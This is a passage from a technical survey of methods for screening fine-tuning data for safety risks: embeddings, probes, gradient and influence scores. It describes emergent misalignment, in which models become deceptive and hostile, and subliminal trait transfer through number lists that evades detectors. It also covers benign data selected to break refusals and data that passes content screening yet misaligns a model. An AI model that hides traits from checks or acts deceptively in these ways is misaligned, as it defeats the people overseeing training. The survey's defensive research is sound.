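A filter that embeds only the prompt must therefore keep both examples or delete both. A prompt's severity is also a poor guide to the severity of the response. In 1,250 interactions with two commercial models, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) found that most responses were less severe than their prompts, while a small share were more severe. The prompts were written for the study to cover a range of severities, so these proportions don't apply to real traffic or training data.

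Embedding only the response makes refusals much easier to recognise. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) embedded GPT-3.5's responses to a single request from users with many different personas, and the refusals and full answers formed separate clusters. They were easy to separate because every response concerned the same request. In mixed data, differences in subject would interfere, although stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" should still keep refusals close together.

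A response loses context when it is embedded without the text it answers. Ghafouri and colleagues encountered this problem in debate data, where "I disagree" may be a reply to "Abortion is murder" but doesn't express a clear position by itself. They dropped such pairs from their training set. A short answer such as "Yes, that's fine" is just as ambiguous in a safety dataset.

If the developer embeds the prompt and response together by averaging over tokens, a 10-token refusal after a 190-token prompt contributes only a twentieth of the embedding. Many jailbreak prompts wrap a harmful request in a story or role-play and are longer than 190 tokens. Rep-Sim avoids this averaging by using the last token's vector, but its accuracy still fell sharply when the safe data included refusals.

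Another option is to embed the prompt and the response separately and join the two vectors, as Min and colleagues do with preferred and rejected responses. The similarity to a reference average is then the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that depends on the response. No such sum can handle these four examples:

| Prompt | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia? | Yes | Harmful |
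| Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia? | No | Safe |
| Is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia? | Yes | Safe |
| Is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia? | No | Harmful |

Suppose the two prompts contribute p₁ and p₂ to the score, and "Yes" and "No" contribute y and n. The harmful examples have a total score of (p₁ + y) + (p₂ + n), and the safe ones have the same total, (p₁ + n) + (p₂ + y). So the harmful examples cannot both score higher than both safe ones, even with a better reference set.

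A model that embeds the prompt and response together can separate safe and unsafe examples better, because the vector for "Yes" then depends on the question before it. But the difference between the questions must also be large enough to matter relative to the rest of the text.

### A few harmful words in a long text

Many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, a step known as mean pooling. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 195 are neutral with vector n and 5 are unsafe with vector u. The average is

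$$\bar{x}=\frac{195\,n+5\,u}{200}=n+\frac{1}{40}\,(u-n)$$

The five unsafe tokens move the average by a fortieth of the distance between the unsafe token vector and the neutral one. If the vectors vary within each group, the shift is at most a fortieth of the largest distance between any unsafe token's vector and any neutral token's vector.

If n and u have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between this text and an entirely neutral one is 0.9997. If the text had only 10 tokens, the same 5 unsafe tokens would lower the similarity to 0.71.

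Even a tiny shift in score would separate unsafe texts from safe ones if subject and style didn't vary so much. Suppose unsafe tokens raise a text's score by 0.025, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The AUROC is then about 0.64.

This calculation exaggerates the problem for current models. Their token vectors are contextual, meaning that the model computes each one from the surrounding text as well as the token. In instructions for building a bomb, even "then" and "it" have vectors that partly reflect the subject, so few of the tokens are neutral. But context probably adds information about the subject more reliably than information about the intent. In a bomb-disposal manual, the vectors for "then" and "it" would also partly reflect the subject of bombs.

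The most direct evidence for dilution comes from gradients, which also combine a contribution from every token. Pan and colleagues found that the gradients of words such as "weapon" in unsafe text helped to identify unsafe training examples, while those of words such as "and" or "the" hardly helped. Gradient similarity had an AUPRC of only 0.047 on ToxicChat when the unsafe reference consisted of whole responses from the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.520 when it consisted of verified unsafe examples. A random ranking would have scored about 0.002.

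Neutral words can't explain all of that gap, because the verified examples contain "and" and "the" too. Unlike the model's own responses, the verified examples came from the training data, so they matched the planted conversations in source and style. Jiao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they used model-written responses as the reference, so the word-by-word comparison is better evidence of dilution than the two AUPRCs.

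The later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, extends the diagnosis to hidden states. *Concept Influence*, from FAR.AI, describes the same kind of distraction in influence functions. When the training data was grouped by meaning, influence functions highlighted clusters about legal frameworks or tax terms simply because those terms appeared in the prompt. Neither result is a measurement of embeddings.

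One remedy is to split each text into short passages, score them separately and keep the most suspicious score. If the 200-token text becomes ten passages of 20 tokens and the unsafe tokens all fall in one passage, they make up a quarter of it instead of a fortieth of the whole text. But each example then has ten chances to cause a false alarm, so a false positive rate of 1% per passage becomes almost 10% per example if the errors are independent. Splitting also separates responses from their prompts, which makes relational harm harder to find.

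### A direction that distance ignores

Even a small shift in an embedding is easy to detect if it always points the same way and the detector measures along that direction. For example, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared the vectors for "X" and "not X" across a range of concepts, using the text encoder of a model that matches images with captions. The difference between the two vectors was 31% of the length of an embedding. These differences mostly pointed the same way across concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

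If "X" and "not X" have vectors of length 1 that differ by a vector of length 0.31, their cosine similarity is 1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95, which is consistent with the high similarities in Cao's polar bear example. The vectors encode the negation, but it lowers their cosine similarity only slightly.

Cao showed that a simple adjustment recovers much of the difference between a sentence and its negation. He left the embedding model unchanged and learned a weight for each entry of the embedding, using examples that grouped a sentence with a paraphrase and a negation. On a harder test with three choices, where guessing gets 33%, the eight models averaged 59% before the adjustment and 74% after the weights were trained on 200 examples.

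A model's hidden states also differ between harmful and benign requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained linear probes to separate the two using the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, which amounts to measuring how far the vector lies along one direction. The probes had an AUROC between 0.958 and 0.973. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report up to 99% accuracy for probes on intermediate layers.

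Distance from an average can miss a direction that a probe finds easily. Suppose embeddings vary along 400 independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and harm adds 2.5 along one of them. A probe on that direction has an AUROC of 0.96. The squared distance from a clean average μ adds up the deviations in every direction:

$$d^2=\sum_{i=1}^{400}(x_i-\mu_i)^2$$

For safe texts, this sum averages 400, with a standard deviation of about 28. Harm adds an average of 2.5² = 6.25, less than a quarter of that standard deviation, so the AUROC is only 0.56. Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking because the spread is already equal in every direction, and the clean examples contain no information about which direction separates harmful texts from safe ones. This weakness is separate from the two-cluster problem and would remain even if the clean examples formed a single cluster.

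An unsafe reference set does somewhat better because its average embedding points partly in the direction of harm, but that average also points towards whatever all texts have in common. Suppose the average embedding of all safe texts has length 10 and is at a right angle to the direction of harm. The typical similarity between two texts is then about 0.2.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to a clean average | 0.52 |
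| Distance from a clean average | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity to an unsafe average | 0.67 |
| Direction from clean average to unsafe average, 30 examples of each | 0.78 |
| Direction from clean average to unsafe average, 300 examples of each | 0.93 |
| Exact direction of harm | 0.96 |

The first three rows use exact averages. The next two use averages estimated from small samples and still do better. Subtracting one average from the other cancels what the safe and unsafe sets share, leaving mostly the direction of harm and sampling error. A developer who has both kinds of example should therefore use both. The sets should match in subject and source, because any other difference between them will also remain after the subtraction.

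In real embeddings, harm may affect many directions, and subjects form clusters. The gap can also be much smaller than the one in the table, as it was in Fomin's comparison of Mahalanobis distance with a probe.

Plots of embeddings can mislead for a related reason. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) projected embeddings from three models onto two dimensions and found no clear separation between benign and malicious prompts. With principal component analysis, one of the projection methods it used, the two dimensions kept only about a quarter of the variation. This method keeps the directions in which texts vary most, which are likely to reflect subject, so it could discard a direction that separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

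### What the direction stands for

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting harmfulness itself. On the prompts that Lee and colleagues used, a classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846, so vocabulary alone accounts for much of the result. The probes also worked almost as well on base models, which had no safety training, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, so the models seem to learn the distinction from ordinary text.

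*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much probes depend on phrasing. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from their training datasets. GPT-4o then rewrote the malicious prompts to make the content harmless while keeping the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to 83% to 100% across the models and datasets tested. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

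This is partly because the benign training examples came from ordinary instruction datasets, so the probes were never trained to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones with the same phrasing. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports a related effect for a different signal, the trend in a model's internal uncertainty. That trend separated harmful prompts from everyday UltraChat requests better than from JailbreakBench's benign prompts, many of which involve drugs or crime.

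Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on malicious prompts from two unfamiliar datasets was between 0% and 43%. These figures may overstate the failure, because accuracy depends on the cut-off. If all the scores in a new dataset are lower, a probe can rank prompts well and still classify nearly all of them as benign. Lee and colleagues found such a shift after fine-tuning models on 100 harmful examples. The AUROC of the original probes stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the original cut-off was 60% or less in 49 of 72 cases. A developer who moves a probe to new data should expect to reset the cut-off.

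These probes take only prompts as input. A probe for screening training data would also have to take the response as input, and its training set would need both refusals and harmful answers to the same requests.

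## Training examples that do damage without harmful content

Some training examples make a model worse without containing harmful content, so even a perfect detector of harmful content would miss them. Fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset can weaken a model's refusals, and some examples weaken them far more than others. The most damaging examples are hard to identify by reading them one at a time, because the damage depends on what the model learns from them.

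### A hundred harmless examples can undo a model's refusals

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) traced this damage to particular examples. They used keyword matching to remove openly harmful material and examples that teach refusal from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of the remaining examples and gave it 520 harmful instructions. A response counted as a successful attack if GPT-3.5 gave it the highest of five harmfulness grades.

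Both methods for choosing the 100 examples use a reference set of ten harmful instructions with harmful answers, all about illegal activities.

- Representation matching picks the examples whose last-token hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to those of the harmful examples. Apart from how it combines the reference examples, this is the same score as Rep-Sim.
- Gradient matching compares parameter changes instead of hidden states. It also uses a safe reference, which pairs the same ten instructions with refusals, and picks examples that are close to the harmful average and far from the safe one.

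The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples from representation matching (unsafe reference) | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples from gradient matching (unsafe and safe references) | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, so the harmless Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the harmful ones. The Alpaca examples also damaged models that were not used to select them. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Chat on the examples selected by representation matching gave a rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples.

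One of the selected examples asks for five tips for staying positive. Representation matching's top picks from Alpaca were all lists or bullet points. Gradient matching selected a wider mix. With the illegal-activities reference, 45 of its 100 examples asked for a list, and with the hate-speech reference, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions.

The format seems to cause much of the damage. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples gave a rate of 39.4%, and 100 random mathematics examples gave 56.3%. He et al. also rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5% without changing what the examples were about. They suggest that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that has learned to start with "1." may be less likely to start with "I'm sorry".

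Representation matching may be less successful than it appears. If the harmful answers in the reference set are numbered steps, other examples may score highly because they are also numbered lists, not because they are related to harm. Rewriting the reference answers as prose and repeating the selection would test this.

The experiment also doesn't show that deleting the 100 examples would make Alpaca safe, because each model trained only on the selected examples. A developer who deleted the 100 examples would still have many other lists in the data.

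### Closeness to harmful data can rank examples backwards

The safe reference turned out to be essential for gradient matching. He and colleagues compared the 100 highest-ranked examples with the 100 lowest-ranked, with and without it:

| Dataset | Reference | Attack success, top 100 | Attack success, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Unsafe only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Unsafe and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
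| Dolly | Unsafe only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Unsafe and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With the unsafe reference alone, the Dolly examples least like the harmful ones were about ten times as damaging as those most like them.

The arithmetic of a training step suggests why. Let g(z) be the gradient for a training example z. A small step on z with learning rate η lowers the loss on a harmful answer by about η g(z)·g(harm), which means that the model becomes more likely to give that answer. But the same step may also make the refusal more likely, for instance by teaching the model to write fluent replies of any kind. What matters is which of the two gains more:

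$$\Delta\log\frac{P(\text{harmful answer})}{P(\text{refusal})}\approx\eta\; g(z)\cdot\left(g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Suppose training on example A lowers the loss on the harmful answer by 0.05 and the loss on the refusal by 0.06, while training on example B lowers the loss on the harmful answer by 0.02 and leaves the loss on the refusal unchanged. If the harmful answer is the only reference, A ranks as more dangerous, even though A moves the model slightly towards refusing and B moves it towards complying.

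Ranking by the difference is called bidirectional (two-sided) anchoring. It uses the same subtraction that helps with average clean and unsafe embeddings, but on gradients. The two references cover the same subjects because they share the same instructions.

Representation matching had no safe reference, and it failed badly on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The 100 problems closest to the harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, while the 100 farthest away gave 47.3%. Random problems gave 41.0%. A developer who deleted the problems closest to the unsafe reference would have removed some of the safest data and kept some of the worst. Gradient matching with both references ranked the problems correctly, with rates of 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. He et al. did not try subtracting similarity to a safe reference when matching hidden states,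 which might have corrected that ranking too.

### Outliers by one measure, typical by another

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found equally damaging examples without any reference set. They started from self-influence, which estimates how much a training step on an example lowers the loss on that same example:

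$$\text{Self-Inf}(z)=g(z)\cdot g(z)=\lVert g(z)\rVert^2$$

A high score means that training on the example would strongly change the model's parameters, and Guan and colleagues treat such examples as outliers. More than 90% of the highest-scoring examples had very short answers. This would be expected if the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. If those gradients were independent and equally long, their average over 100 tokens would have a hundredth of the squared length of a single token's gradient.

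Very short answers do damage a model's refusals, but the resulting model also answers harmful questions in a word or two. Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted the score to favour longer answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 examples and had GPT-4 grade its responses to 330 harmful prompts from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
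| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples from two-sided anchoring (unsafe and safe references) | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 examples with the highest adjusted self-influence (no reference) | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the score to 3.55. Adjusted self-influence did at least as well as two-sided anchoring without using a reference set, scoring higher on Dolly and about the same on Alpaca.

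Two widely used moderation tools flagged far fewer of these examples than of an openly harmful set, so they were little help. Adding safety examples to the training data worked better. As few as five reduced the harmfulness score, and this defence doesn't require knowing which examples are dangerous.

An outlier in this sense need not be unusual in meaning. A one-word answer to a geography question is close to many similar questions in any text embedding. The Portuguese recipe among billing questions is unusual in meaning, but training on it would change little in a model that already writes good Portuguese recipes.

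In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for typical examples. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the similarity of the model's hidden states, again with no reference set, and found that each cluster held a different question format. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions was 15.7% more damaging than fine-tuning on the 100 examples closest to a set of harmful ones. On Dolly, the difference was 16.3%.

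Hsiung et al. conclude that groups of very similar examples are dangerous because a model overfits to them. But their comparison doesn't isolate similarity, because their cluster consisted of lists, and He et al. had already found that even random lists are damaging. Testing an equally tight cluster of something else, such as translation requests, would show whether similarity does any harm by itself.

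A request for tips on motivation has dozens of close neighbours in Alpaca, so a nearest-neighbour score against a clean reference would rank it among the most normal examples in the dataset. An unsafe reference may catch it, but could miss a one-word answer whose only unusual feature is its gradient norm. Deleting every list and every short answer would remove both kinds of example, but it would also remove a lot of useful data.

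The damage also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues trained their own chat models from Llama-2 base models, using 5,000 safety examples that were either as similar as possible to the later fine-tuning data or as different as possible. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model gave harmful responses to 44.7% of test prompts if its safety data had been similar and 39.7% if it had been different. For a 13B model fine-tuned on chat summaries, the figures were 80.3% and 70.0%. But when they fine-tuned the 7B model on openly harmful examples, the version with different safety data did slightly worse, at 69.7% compared with 67.0%.

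In most of these tests, fine-tuning did more damage when the training data was closer to the safety data, which pairs harmful prompts with safe responses. Safety data is an obvious choice for a clean reference, and a developer who used it that way would assume that training data close to it is safe. But the experiment varied only the safety data, so it doesn't show that the individual fine-tuning examples closest to the safety data are the most damaging.

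### In audio, the kind of closeness that matters varies by model

A recording can resemble a harmful request in what the speaker says or in how it sounds. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested different kinds of similarity separately. They fine-tuned three models that accept speech on harmless spoken questions. To select the questions, they compared each one with a set of spoken harmful prompts and kept the 25% that were closest to any prompt in the set.

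The distances come from three outside embedding models. One embeds only the transcript, one mainly captures voice and recording conditions, and one captures both the words and the sound. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response.

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random 25% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
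| Closest 25% by meaning | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Closest 25% by sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| Closest 25% by both | 33.1% | 21.4% | 30.1% |

Closeness in meaning predicted the damage very well for Kimi-Audio but poorly for Qwen2.5-Omni. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the questions closest in sound made it safer than before. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts sound before passing it to its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the sound and loses details of the voice, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes on most of them.

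The smaller gaps in the table may be noise. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on random questions, the rate was 5.4% with a quarter of the data, 2.9% with half and 32.7% with three quarters. The amount of data can't easily explain these differences. All the harmful prompts also came from one speech synthesiser, so training examples may count as close in sound partly because they resemble a synthetic voice.

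Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts of the questions closest in meaning, and its rate fell to 2.1%. Training on recordings of the same questions had raised it to 20.2%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage than the recordings, with rates of 16.4% and 9.4%. The words were the same in both versions, so a score that depends only on the words could not have predicted these differences.

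Selecting the data farthest from the unsafe reference was a useful precaution for some models. After training on the 25% of examples least similar to it in meaning, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 both had a rate of 3.3%, lower than before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was 5.2%, no better than after training on random questions.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, described in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a model picks up a trait from text that has nothing to do with that trait. A teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, writes something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists often develops the same preference, provided that both began as the same model.

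Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that wasn't a plain list of positive whole numbers below 1,000, and kept 30,000 for each animal. Llama students trained on these replies named the teacher's favourite animal in almost 100% of their answers about animals they liked.

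A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin helps. Let δ be a small change to the original model's parameters that gives the teacher its trait. On number prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how those outputs respond to each parameter. The student starts from the original parameters and takes a gradient step to match the teacher's outputs, which moves its parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

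$$\delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the trait, and usually moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. For a student with a different origin, a different matrix K replaces the first J, and the overlap becomes η(Kδ)·(Jδ), which can be positive or negative. The calculation only covers small parameter changes, so it is suggestive at best for a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt.

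Experiments support the requirement that the teacher and student share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and collected its answers to unrelated Alpaca instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve. Its accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after, compared with 9.3% for a control.

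This leaves a semantic detector with nothing to find. Hadley and Gultepe compared the original model's average hidden states on 512 lists from a teacher with a trait and 512 lists from a model without one, which is close to comparing two mean embeddings. The difference showed no relation to the animal. Average gradients were related to the animal in some cases, but only when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by adding a vector to its hidden states, not when they had used a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues also asked other language models to find the trait in the data, but the models failed.

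The lists do differ statistically. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a teacher's first number became more predictable over the course of pretraining as subliminal learning grew stronger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. A developer might detect such a shift across a whole dataset by comparing it with many ordinary lists from the same model, but that would not reveal the trait. An embedding model that places texts by meaning is unlikely to preserve the differences between lists of numbers.

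It is less settled whether the shift has any connection to meaning. Hadley and Gultepe argue that it comes from accidental structure in the model's weights. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should weaken a signal built on learned associations. If they are right, a teacher that loves lions and one that loves tigers would not necessarily write similar lists. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, which suggests that some of the signal is shared between similar traits.

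The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest for additions of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When training and testing used the same ChatGPT-style prompt, a student model's answers named wolves up to 97.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. When testing used a different prompt, the figure was as low as 0.3%.

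Hadley and Gultepe found almost complete subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues found none, so small details of the set-up must matter a great deal. The effect's fragility is only partly reassuring, because commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

A developer can protect against subliminal learning without detecting it. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, and data from a model with a different origin mostly doesn't carry the signal. Records of which model wrote each example are therefore more useful here than a similarity score.

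### Insecure code that changes behaviour everywhere

Emergent misalignment is the opposite problem, in which training on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly across many topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The resulting models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming. Roh and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper from Betley's group, report that this happens in up to 50% of cases.

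Two controls show how much the effect depends on context. Models trained on 6,000 matching examples of secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not change either when the user in the examples wanted it for a security course.

One explanation is that a model treats its training data as evidence about who is writing. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who writes vulnerable code for a class is not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's hidden states that seem to represent this kind of character even before fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to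 45.4% of cases.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and notes that some researchers point to the training process itself. The effect is far more robust than subliminal learning and appears across model families and sizes, even when training adds only the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

Unlike a list of numbers, insecure code has a subject that an embedding can detect, but how much this helps depends on the reference set. An unsafe reference made of harmful conversations will probably miss the code because the texts have little in common. A clean reference that contains no code will flag secure and insecure code alike. An unsafe reference made of insecure code should find the code in the dataset, but a score based only on subject would rank secure and insecure code similarly. In a long and otherwise normal program, the flaw may be a single command, such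 as one that lets every user of a computer change a file.

The security-course examples are even harder to distinguish from the damaging ones because their code is the same. An embedding of the response alone cannot separate them, and embeddings of the whole examples differ only because of the user's request. A program that checks code for security holes would find the flaws better than an embedding, but it would also flag these harmless examples.

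Scores that use the model can sometimes detect more. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored examples by their gradient similarity to each model's own misaligned answers, which separated insecure code from secure code with AUROCs of 0.604 and 0.865 on two models. Hidden states may also help predict where the damage will spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the more the hidden states for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. This could help a developer decide which behaviours to test, but it doesn't identify the examples responsible.

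In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass content screening and still misalign a model.

Bad training data is harder to screen when it covers many subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it covered more subjects. A reference set of unsafe examples would need to include each subject, and each subject would have fewer bad examples among its good ones.

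## Scores that use the model being trained

A training example has the same general-purpose embedding whichever model the developer trains, but it can do much more damage to some models than to others. Training on the same spoken questions ruined Kimi-Audio's refusals but had little effect on Qwen2.5-Omni's. A score can reflect such differences only if it uses the model being trained. The simplest such method, Rep-Sim, takes its embeddings from the model's hidden states. Other methods use only part of the hidden state, estimate how an example would change the model, or compare the example with what the model would have written anyway. Most of these need more computation than Rep-Sim, and retraining experiments have given conflicting results on whether they make the resulting model safer.

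### Directions and layers in the hidden states

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe a score called SAFT that uses the training set as its own reference. They subtract the average hidden state μ from each example's hidden state h(z), and find the direction v along which the results vary most. The score is the squared distance along that direction:

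$$s(z)=\big((h(z)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The highest scores get flagged. A small set of 100 labelled examples determines the cut-off and how many directions to use.

Choi and colleagues tested SAFT on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. With 30% harmful, the AUROC was 0.687 using one direction and 0.593 using 32. At the chosen cut-off, SAFT with one direction had a precision of 54% and a recall of 59%, which means it flagged about 980 pairs, of which about 450 were safe.

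SAFT works only if harm is the main way the examples differ. If the average hidden states of harmful and safe examples are a distance D apart, and a share λ of the data is harmful, the gap contributes λ(1 − λ)D² to the variance along the line between them. This is 0.21D² when 30% of the data is harmful but only about 0.01D² when 1% is. At 1%, the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect subject or format, and SAFT would flag examples with an unusual subject or format.

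LARF, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, uses both an unsafe and a safe reference. The two sets contain the same harmful instructions, with harmful answers in one and refusals in the other. The score is the difference between an example's similarities to the two averages:

$$s(z)=\cos\big(h(z),r_{\text{unsafe}}\big)-\cos\big(h(z),r_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

This is the same subtraction used in two-sided anchoring, applied to hidden states instead of gradients, and it improved the ranking. With the unsafe reference alone, the 1,000 highest-ranked Alpaca examples did less damage to Llama-3-8B, and the 1,000 lowest-ranked did more, than with the subtraction.

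Li and colleagues also chose the layer LARF uses by experiment. They strengthened and weakened each layer's weights by 10% and 20%, then counted refusals on harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse by mistake. They took hidden states from the layer where the count changed most, which was the 13th in two Llama models and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B.

To test the ranking, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 Alpaca examples and measured its attack success rate on the HarmBench prompts:

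| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Random | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Two-sided anchoring on gradients | 35.0% | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| LARF | 35.5% | 39.0% | 31.0% |

LARF also needed much less compute, scoring Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, compared with three hours on four GPUs for the gradient version.

Format could explain much of the result. Of LARF's top 1,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with about 276 in an average thousand. The answers were also about 2.5 times as long as average, so the model trained on far more text than it did with random examples. A control group of randomly chosen examples with list answers of the same length would show how much the hidden states add to a simple rule about format.

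*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* introduces Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), which is meant to counter dilution by neutral words. In the earlier example of a 200-token text with five unsafe tokens, giving each neutral token a tenth of its normal weight would raise the unsafe tokens' share of the average from 2.5% to about 20%. DRA outperformed existing detectors, mostly moderation classifiers, at finding jailbreaks and gender bias. Deciding which tokens are neutral is hard, because a word like "nurse" is ordinary in most biographies but is the only unsafe part of the ones Pan and colleagues planted.

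### Gradients and influence functions

A hidden state describes an example, while a gradient describes what training on the example would do. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss on the example changes as that parameter changes. Gradient similarity is the cosine similarity between the gradients g of a training example z and a reference example z′:

$$\text{GradSim}(z,z')=\cos\big(g(z),g(z')\big)$$

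LESS makes this practical for language models. It uses only the gradients of a LoRA adapter, and adjusts each training gradient as Adam, a common training algorithm, would when updating the model. It then compresses the result with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors. In tests on Llama-2-7B, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that LESS stores 32 kilobytes per example, compared with 8 megabytes for an uncompressed LoRA gradient. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, because short answers tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the ranking.

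Gradient similarity considers a single training step. Influence functions estimate something closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how the finished model would differ if z had never been in the data. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of all n examples cancel. Removing z upsets this balance, and the parameters shift by about H⁻¹g(z)/n to restore it. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the resulting change in the loss on the reference example is

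$$I(z,z')=g(z')^{\top}H^{-1}g(z)$$

A high score means that removing z would make the reference answer less likely.

The Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second. The reference gradient is (1, 1), training example A has the gradient (2, 0), and B has (0, 1).

- Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1.
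- With it, A scores 2/100 = 0.02 and B scores 1.

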